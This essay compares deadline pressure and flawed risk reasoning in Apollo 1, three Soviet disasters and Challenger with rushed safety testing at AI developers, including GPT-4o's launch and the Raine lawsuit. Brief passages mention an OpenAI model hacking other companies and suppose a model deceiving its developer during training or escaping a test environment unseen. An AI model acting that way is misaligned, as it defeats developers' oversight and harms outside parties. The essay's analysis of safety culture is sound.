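The Board did not name the schedule as a cause in any of its 11 findings. It came closest when it said that revisions to the test procedure had arrived too late for the test team to become familiar with them, though it found that these revisions had not contributed to the accident. It also listed poor wiring, poor workmanship and unfinished engineering changes. It attributed some of these failings to problems of management and of relations between NASA's centres and the contractor, but did not attribute any to the deadline.

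This silence is only weak evidence that the deadline was harmless. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, most of the Board's members worked for NASA, and many reporters doubted that the full story would ever come out. In NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, the members worried that readers would take their list of defects as an indictment of the whole crewed space programme.

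Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director, blamed the schedule. By his later account, he told his staff a few days after the fire that they had been "too gung ho" about the schedule and had shut out the problems they saw every day. The Senate committee that investigated the accident put more weight on overconfidence after years of safe tests in pure oxygen. Writers disagree about how to divide the blame between NASA and its contractor, North American. Mike Gray's *Angle of Attack* (1992), a sympathetic account of North American's chief engineer on Apollo, stresses that NASA chose the pure oxygen and the hatch.

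The deadline and the overconfidence probably explain different parts of the accident. With more time, technicians could have finished the wiring and removed more of the flammable material. But NASA would not have used the extra weeks to lower the oxygen pressure, because it had used similar conditions on the pad for the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft and thought them safe. In terms of the testing model, the deadline gave NASA more to lose by waiting, but its larger mistake was estimating the hazard of this test as close to zero.

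### How much slack the Moon race left

NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after the fire, until Apollo 7 in October 1968. The Board had argued in NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that a quick way out would help a crew only on the ground, so the spacecraft also had to be much less likely to burn. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while it was on the launch pad.

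Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, more than five months before Kennedy's deadline. If NASA had postponed the rehearsal by several weeks to clear out the cabin, it would very probably still have met the deadline.

The long pause delayed the programme by less than its length because only part of the work stopped. Engineers continued to work on the Moon rocket, which first flew in November 1967, and on the lunar module, the landing craft, which was also late. NASA would have had to wait for both anyway. Some Apollo veterans believed that without the fire they would have missed the deadline, because the redesign removed faults that would have stopped them later.

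But NASA also recovered time by taking new risks. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the rocket's first crewed flight, although engines had failed on the previous flight. If Apollo 8 had ended in disaster, the programme might well have missed its date. NASA was also lucky that the Soviet programme was having serious trouble of its own.

Nobody in January 1967 could have known how much spare time the schedule had. A delay causes a missed deadline only if it exceeds the spare time, so managers who don't know how much they have are right to guard every week, including weeks they could safely have spent on testing. Commercial AI developers rarely face a single final date. They lose customers or prestige gradually as a rival moves ahead, although a planned launch can create a fixed date inside the company.

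### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. The paper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some of those testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluated o3 before its release, also said it had relatively little time to do so.

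OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is possible, but the number of weeks can't settle it, because in the testing model a shorter test period can leave the product either safer or more dangerous. The unhurried firm in that model tests for 20.2 weeks and stops at a residual hazard of 0.8%. If automation makes each week of testing as effective as four, the firm stops after 7.8 weeks with a hazard of 0.2%. If a rival's arrival also makes delay five times as costly, the firm stops after 4.6 weeks with a hazard of 1%, slightly higher than before despite its much better tests.

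Automated tests are also most useful for dangers that people already know how to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Before Apollo 1, running through the checklist faster would not have protected the crew, because nobody had included a cabin fire on it.

#### The launch of GPT-4o

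The fullest public evidence of hurried testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Three anonymous sources told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with making bioweapons. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and invited employees to a party before testing began. The tests took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which quotes one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

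According to Windows Central, an OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. OpenAI's August 2024 system card rated the model's catastrophic risk as medium, a level at which the company's safety framework allowed release. Nobody has shown that the hurried tests missed a catastrophic danger. Still, these accounts are more direct evidence that a launch date rushed safety testing than anything in the Apollo Board's findings.

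#### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit links the hurry to a death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, one day before Google launched a competing Gemini model (PPC Land). They say this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The Washington Post's sources support the claim that OpenAI rushed the tests to meet a date, but their published accounts do not show that it chose the date because of Google.

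It is also unclear whether longer testing would have prevented Adam's death. The staff who complained about the schedule were testing for catastrophic dangers, not for harm to users in distress. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Adam's parents, the Raines, point to a different problem, the way OpenAI tested for self-harm. GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used conversations with several exchanges. The Raines infer that the company had relied almost entirely on single questions before the launch.

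If they are right, more weeks of the same test would not have revealed the weakness, though extra time might have allowed someone to design a better test. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines also allege that, five days before the launch, the company dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to stay in the conversation and offer support. That would have been a decision about how the product should behave, which more testing might not have changed.

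OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In November 2025, it told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. It argued that the family's claims were barred by Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits, according to the press report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

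The allegation about testing remains unproven. OpenAI said in a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it would follow the court's decision on which chat transcripts to make public. Other plaintiffs have since repeated the claim that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week, including in Tech Justice Law Project's June complaint, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October 2026. California sued in November, alleging that the company had developed AI without adequate safeguards.

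### Anthropic's decision to wait

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Developers still sometimes wait. In August, OpenAI postponed the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Like NASA in 1967, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. Its systems had recently hacked other companies.

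Anthropic announced a delay in November without having had a comparable incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

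Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but he has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply be between training runs and using its computers for other work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. Investors showed no sign of alarm, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), though a single day's trading can reflect many things.

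The delay may slow AI progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold, much as work on the Moon rocket continued while NASA's astronauts stayed on the ground.

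A shorter wait could matter more if Anthropic repeated it. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

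These estimates measure how much a delay slows the technology, not how much safer it makes a model. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could prevent a serious failure even if it delayed capabilities by only three days. If the forecast is right, developers also have a weaker excuse for not waiting. Anthropic may still lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late, but it would lose only a few days of progress towards more capable AI.

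## Political deadlines and secrecy: three Soviet disasters

Boeing feared losing airlines to Airbus, and an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Soviet organisations that built missiles, spacecraft and airliners had no shareholders or profits to protect, but some of them also rushed their work and had fatal accidents. They worked for political leaders who wanted to beat a rival state, as NASA did in the 1960s, but they did not have to explain their failures to an elected legislature or a free press. Their disasters help to separate the effects of rivalry from those of the profit motive.

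### The R-16 explosion

In October 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing to test the R-16, a missile that Mikhail Yangel had designed to carry nuclear warheads to the United States. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin commanded the missile forces that would use it and chaired the State Commission in charge of the tests, so the main customer also decided when to launch.

Nedelin and Yangel hoped to launch by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites the memoirs of Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket designer, who recalled that the first launch had been planned for July 1961 until Nedelin brought it forward.

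The launch team fuelled the missile on 23 October with poisonous, corrosive propellants that ignite on contact with each other. A fault in the control panel then burst the wrong membranes, the seals that kept propellant out of the pipes leading to the engines. Without those seals, the missile could stay fuelled on the pad for two days at most. The team had no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile would have been too corroded to launch. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, later said that his team had proposed draining it anyway and that their superiors refused.

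Technicians therefore repaired a fully fuelled missile and ran several tests at once. After one test, someone left the sequencing switch, which activates the missile's systems in order, in its post-launch position. By the time staff in the bunker noticed, the team had powered up the batteries and burst the second stage's membranes, leaving a single valve between the propellants and the engine. As the switch turned back to zero, it opened that valve, and the second-stage engine fired into the full tank below it. This happened about 30 minutes before the planned launch, with some 250 people around the missile.

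Most of them should not have been there. Gerchik and the officer responsible for testing the R-16 felt unable to enforce the safety rules against Nedelin, their superior, who was sitting on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. Yangel survived because he had gone to smoke a cigarette with colleagues, two of whom reportedly hoped to persuade him to accept another delay.

The explosion killed Nedelin. An official list recorded 74 deaths, 16 of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies, for a total of 92. Another count puts the toll at 126, and The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150.

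The link to the anniversary comes from participants' later accounts, as do reports that the Kremlin phoned Nedelin at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. The investigating commission blamed the design of the control system, managers' overconfidence and the order in which the team did the work. Its published conclusions do not mention the anniversary, though a commission of senior officials had little reason to blame the country's leaders.

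On 24 October the anniversary was still two weeks away, so the two-day limit on the fuelled missile was the more urgent pressure. That limit applied only because managers had fuelled a missile that was already giving trouble and then would not write it off. Nedelin sat beside the missile, which suggests that he thought the danger was small and was not knowingly risking other people's lives to meet a deadline.

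### Soyuz 1

By early 1967 the Soviet Union had sent nobody into space for almost two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. Soviet leaders wanted a dramatic return, in which two new Soyuz spacecraft would dock in orbit and two cosmonauts would spacewalk from one to the other.

The preparations went badly, as Asif Siddiqi describes in *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA in 2000. Engineers found 2,123 defects in the first flight model, and ground tests planned for one month took four. Two of seven parachute drop tests failed. In November 1966 the first uncrewed Soyuz used up most of its steering propellant within 15 minutes of reaching orbit, and it blew itself up when its return path took it towards China. In December a rocket failed to lift off. Its escape system then fired unexpectedly and set the rocket alight, and the explosion killed one person.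 In February a third spacecraft came down in the Aral Sea with a hole through its base and sank, and any crew would have died.

Most of the engineers recommended launching a crew instead of making another uncrewed flight. They pointed out that many of the failures had been in automatic systems that a pilot could have overridden. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the redesigned heat shield needed more testing.

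On 14 April technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft to the State Commission for Soyuz, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, and at the same meeting the commission decided to begin fuelling the rockets. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, the general who oversaw the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but had no "sufficiently weighty grounds to object". The launch would go ahead unless someone could show why it shouldn't, and a general feeling that the spacecraft was not ready was not enough to stop it.

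Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, a sensor he needed for steering did not work, and controllers cancelled the second launch. After one failed attempt to return, Komarov lined up the spacecraft by hand, using a procedure no cosmonaut had practised. The engineers had been partly right about what a pilot could do, but he could do nothing about the parachutes. The main parachute jammed in its container. The small parachute meant to pull it out stayed attached above the reserve and kept the reserve from filling with air. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing him.

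The official inquiry concluded that a difference in air pressure had squeezed the parachute against the walls of its container. Siddiqi finds another explanation more likely. When technicians baked a protective coating onto the spacecraft, they left the covers off the parachute containers, so the coating also formed a rough surface inside them. Those who knew stayed silent to avoid incriminating themselves. The technicians had treated the second spacecraft the same way, so its crew would probably have died too if it had flown.

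#### How much did the deadline matter?

There is good evidence that the Soyuz programme was under pressure. According to the design bureau's official history, a deputy minister held meetings in the assembly shop every morning and signed lists of bonuses for faster work. Siddiqi adds that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary responsible for space, wanted the flight to go ahead.

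The evidence that officials wanted a particular date is weaker. Siddiqi says only that there is reason to believe they timed the flight to fall close to May Day. An émigré engineer from the bureau said that the Communist Party had ordered the launch, and repeated a rumour that the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, had objected. Mishin said in 1990 that he had always been under pressure from above, but that deadlines did not explain any mistakes, because no supervisor would have approved a system he did not trust. Mishin had recommended the flight, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. Siddiqi concludes that pressure worked mostly without explicit orders, because designers understood that their jobs might depend on a success.

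One more uncrewed test would probably have saved Komarov if engineers had used his spacecraft, because it would have crashed with nobody on board. If the fault came from a coating error found only on Soyuz 1 and Soyuz 2, a test of another spacecraft might not have revealed it. The previous capsule had the same type of parachute and came down without crashing.

In a better-known story, Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, helped compile a list of 203 faults that officials suppressed. The story comes from *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, who relied on the recollections of a former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev. According to Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*, historians call this version grossly inaccurate, and Robert Krulwich, who popularised it on an NPR blog, has accepted that it contains errors.

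Managers reported about half that number of anomalies to the body that could stop the launch, and it carried on. This documented version is more useful for understanding the accident than the legend, in which officials bury a warning, because it shows that making sure such warnings reached the top was not enough to stop the launch.

### The Tu-144

The Soviet Union developed the Tu-144, a supersonic airliner, in competition with the British and French Concorde. It first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. Judging by the date, the engineers seem to have hurried to fly it before the year ended, but this doesn't show that they skipped any particular test. The government had originally wanted the first aircraft in 1966, so it was already about two years late.

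On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground. French and Soviet investigators found no fault in the aircraft and could not establish the cause. They suggested that the pilot might have reacted sharply to a French fighter that was photographing the flight, and that a crew member holding a camera might have fallen against the controls. Others suspect that the crew flew too aggressively to outdo Concorde, which also performed at the show. If so, rivalry contributed to the crash by encouraging a dangerous manoeuvre rather than by rushing the aircraft's development.

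The state airline, Aeroflot, began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 in November 1977, on a single route from Moscow to Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. It stopped after seven months and 55 flights, days after a newer version of the aircraft caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew. Concorde was also a costly state project intended to win national prestige, but it carried passengers from January 1976 until 2003, so this kind of rivalry does not always lead to an early withdrawal.

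The Tu-144 is therefore the weakest of the three cases for the argument about deadlines. The Soviet government won the race to a first flight without gaining a useful aircraft, but there is no good evidence that the race killed anyone.

### Pressure without a market

The R-16 and Soyuz cases show that dangerous production pressure can arise without a profit motive, from an official's wish to please a superior or a designer's fear of dismissal. The Soviet system also had competition. Yangel and Sergei Korolev, whose bureau built the Soyuz, competed for the state's missile work, and both depended on the favour of the same few leaders.

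A buyer in a market who doubts a product can go elsewhere, but the R-16's main customer was on the launch pad demanding progress. Bereaved families could not sue, and newspapers would not investigate. In terms of the testing model, the people in charge had a lot to lose from delay, and less to lose from failure than they would have had in a country where voters and courts could respond.

#### What secrecy concealed

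Two days after the R-16 explosion, Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' relatives to tell the same story. Officials at first refused to tell doctors which chemical had poisoned the survivors they were treating. The Soviet press did not publish an account of the explosion until 1989.

The authorities handled Soyuz 1 differently, announcing Komarov's death within about 12 hours and attributing it to tangled parachute cords. But they had given the earlier uncrewed spacecraft the names of ordinary satellites, so the public did not know how badly the tests had gone. While the systems on Komarov's spacecraft were failing in orbit, the official news agency reported that the flight was going to plan.

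The Soviet teams made repairs despite the secrecy. After the R-16 explosion, investigators recommended more tests and a safer order of work. After Soyuz 1, they called for a wider parachute container with polished walls and for photographs of the packing. But if the explanation about the coating is right, they never officially learned what had gone wrong, because fear of punishment kept the technicians silent, as it can in an open society too.

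Secrecy did more to stop teams in other countries from learning. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986. Gerovitch notes in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Manned Space Program* that the state also kept the names of many early cosmonauts secret for more than 25 years. Americans had their own warnings of the fire risk, including a 1965 fire in an oxygen-rich US Navy diving chamber that killed two men. This casts doubt on some writers' suggestion that news of Bondarenko's death might have prevented the Apollo 1 fire.

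American inquiries were more open. NASA published the Apollo board's findings, and Congress held hearings. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, another board publicly criticised NASA's "production pressures" and "allegiance to hierarchy". But *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* recounts that the board traced this culture back to the Challenger accident of 1986, which had also led to a public inquiry. Publishing findings lets outsiders learn from an accident and criticise those responsible, but does not ensure that the organisation changes.

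### Deadlines in the rivalry between the United States and China

The Soviet cases help distinguish real deadlines from claimed ones. A deadline is real if missing it loses something that cannot be recovered later. The two-day limit on the fuelled R-16 was real, but the 7 November deadline was not, since launching a day later would have produced the same missile. Soviet officials often set dates that meant even less. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a February 1967 decree scheduled the first launch of the N1 Moon rocket for that autumn or earlier, which nobody at the time considered realistic.

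American and Chinese leaders both say their country must not fall behind in AI. In November 2026 Reuters reported that President Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its commerce ministry also said in October 2026 that one aim of its proposed controls on AI exports was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported.

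None of these statements requires a developer to release a particular model by a particular day. Trump's condition has no date, and China's goal is too general to be missed on a particular day. The statements are closer to the general Soviet wish to stay ahead of the Americans than to Nedelin's 7 November deadline. That kind of pressure is harder to test than a launch date. Trump did not say how far behind would be too far, so opponents can argue that almost any safety rule that takes time fails his condition.

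The US military has set something closer to a political deadline. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to make it possible to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and the department will have to fit its own testing into that time. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. But the deadline applies to the military's adoption of models that companies have already released, and there is no public evidence that it has led to an accident.

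The wider race has a real deadline if a short lead in AI would give one country a lasting military advantage, because then a few months could matter a great deal. If the other country could catch up a year later, as the Soviet Union and the United States repeatedly did with missiles, the deadline would be mostly claimed rather than real. Officials who invoke the race seldom say which situation they mean.

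A larger American lead in AI might leave more time for safety work, as some people argue, but Soyuz 1 is a reason to doubt that this would happen automatically. NASA's long pause after the Apollo 1 fire eased the pressure on the Soviet programme. In March, Kamanin suggested on Warsaw radio that American haste had caused the deaths and that Soviet engineers were not in a hurry. Six weeks later, the Soviet Union launched Komarov on Soyuz 1. Air & Space magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* describes the mission as an attempt to retake the initiative while the Americans were still recovering. Soviet leaders could have used the pause for another test, but they used it to try to get ahead.

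### Would secrecy hide an AI accident?

A Soviet-style cover-up of a chatbot's failures would be difficult when millions of people use it. Users can publish what it tells them, and families can sue, as the Raines did. Employees talk to reporters, which is how the public learned about the hurried testing of GPT-4o. California's SB 53 requires some developers to report critical safety incidents. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign researchers can look for faults in them without the developer's permission.

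These checks work less well before release. If a model deceived its developer during training or broke out of a test environment, there might be no outside witness and no physical damage. The developer could have honest reasons to withhold details that might help a competitor or show criminals how to repeat the attack. Staff whose mistake contributed to the incident would have the same reason to keep quiet as the technicians who left the covers off the parachute containers.

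Outsiders would find it harder to learn about failures of military AI. If an AI system contributed to a strike on the wrong target, the armed forces could blame the operator and classify the records, and courts might be reluctant to make them public. Investigators inside the military might still find and correct the fault, as Soviet engineers did with the R-16. But companies that sold similar models to hospitals or banks might never hear about it, nor might the other country's armed forces, whose own systems could have the same weakness.

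## Treating past success as proof of safety: Challenger

The Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 accidents each killed the first crew to use a new spacecraft. The space shuttle had already flown 24 times without losing anyone when Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. After several of those flights, engineers had found damage to the part that later failed on Challenger, and NASA came to treat each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

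### How the joint worked

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, traced the disaster to a joint in the right-hand booster, one of two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments, and the joints between the segments had to keep burning gas from escaping.

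Two rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around each joint, one behind the other, with putty in front to shield them from the heat. When the booster ignited, the rising pressure pushed on the putty and the air behind it, which forced the first ring into the gap between the steel parts and sealed the joint. If that ring failed, the second was meant to seal the joint the same way.

In 1977 Thiokol filled a casing with water at high pressure and found that the steel parts bent away from each other, widening the gap. The company did not expect this to cause serious trouble. But Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended changing it. In 1978 and 1979 he drafted two memos of protest for his branch chief to sign, and the commission found no reply to either.

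By December 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, which made the first ring a single point of failure. NASA required a backup, so officials waived the requirement the following March, about a week before the next launch. Some of them still considered the second ring a backup. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve the waiver, told the commission he had assumed that both seals would work most of the time.

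### Accepting more damage

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, technicians found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring little more than a quarter of an inch thick. NASA did not discuss this at the review before the next flight.

When two joints eroded in a similar way in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. Based on that margin of about 5%, NASA recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

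In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and in one of them heat reached the second ring. Thiokol told NASA that cold had made this more likely and that it could happen again, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable".

That June, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Only the second ring, which was also damaged, had held back the gas.

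Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by placing a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. He told the commission that a constraint required NASA to check whether the latest damage fell within its previous experience. But each flight with worse damage widened the range of damage that counted as previous experience.

One of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. To test the rings for leaks, technicians forced air between them, which could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers knew about the holes, but at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

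In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and the company set up a team to fix the joint. By October the team's members were complaining of obstruction. In December, with the work unfinished, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed in its tracking system. When the commission asked why, Brian Russell, who had written the request, replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA staff entered the closure five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

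The physicist Richard Feynman criticised the reasoning behind these decisions in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned to only a third of the depth needed to make a ring fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was designed to carry. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not meant to crack at all.

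He found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some people at NASA argued for counting only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had failed.

### Where the pressure came from

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical. According to GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, NASA originally planned up to 60 flights a year and had cut that to 24 before the accident. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986.

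The commission concluded that NASA would probably not have achieved even those 15 flights. Training was falling behind, and mechanics had taken 45 of the roughly 300 parts they needed for Challenger from other shuttles. NASA held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle's boosters also had damaged O-rings, but inspectors did not finish examining the boosters until four days after the review.

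Some of the programme's deadlines were real. Two spacecraft bound for Jupiter had to leave in May or early June 1986 or wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA had also postponed Challenger's launch several times, most recently on 27 January because of crosswinds. But the commission found no evidence for rumours that outsiders had pressed NASA to launch in time for President Reagan's State of the Union speech.

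Competition played a smaller part. The shuttle competed for commercial satellite launches with Europe's Ariane rocket and with American expendable rockets, which fly only once. The commission's chapter on pressure discusses NASA's promises to customers but does not mention Ariane. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission said that the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher had created "relentless pressure". By this account, NASA was under pressure largely because its most important customer, the US government, had few alternatives to the shuttle.

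Thiokol did have to worry about rivals, which gave it reasons both to fix the joint and to please NASA. In another memo that July, Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the problem soon.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. That evening they held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to fill the gap quickly, like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge".

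Thiokol had tested how temperature affected the rings by squeezing one between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In a booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy later told the commission he had objected because Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight,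 after 24 successful launches under the existing rules, and NASA might not be able to meet it until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until, by Boisjoly's account, it was clear nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

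Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as the worst previous case and still seal, and that if it didn't, the second ring was in position to do so. But the second ring was a dependable backup only in the first fraction of a second, before the joint opened, and the engineers were concerned that cold would slow the rings.

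Normally Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not prove that the motor would fail. Nikolai Kamanin had been in much the same position before Soyuz 1, with doubts about the flight but no grounds strong enough to stop it.

The senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about Thiokol's original recommendation. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that if he had known about the 53°F limit, he would not have launched below it. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger took off, 22°F colder than on any earlier flight.

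### The missing flights

To judge whether cold mattered, the managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. But the managers left out the flights without damage, which were nearly all warm.

The commission put the undamaged flights back into the comparison. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings in the joints between booster segments, the type that failed on Challenger. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above did. One of those 20 should not count because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, which leaves seven damaged flights out of 23. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among those seven is about 1 in 250.

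Damage was still more common on cold flights among those made after NASA raised the leak-test pressure in these joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure might otherwise have explained the pattern, since all four cold flights came after the change. The commission's table lists 15 flights after the change, with damage on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warm ones. The odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 90, though the numbers are small.

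In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley calculated what NASA could have concluded from data available before the launch. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced that chance to about 2%. The University of Waterloo has used their paper to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

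The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extrapolates far below the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The estimated 2% risk at 60°F is also alarming, since it means losing one shuttle in every 50 flights. Waiting for a warmer day would probably have saved this crew, but it would not have made the joint safe.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful launches would have been weak evidence even if none of them had shown any damage. Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. This falls to 5% when

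*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%

At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above 11.7%, or roughly one flight in nine.

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about one in every 68 flights.

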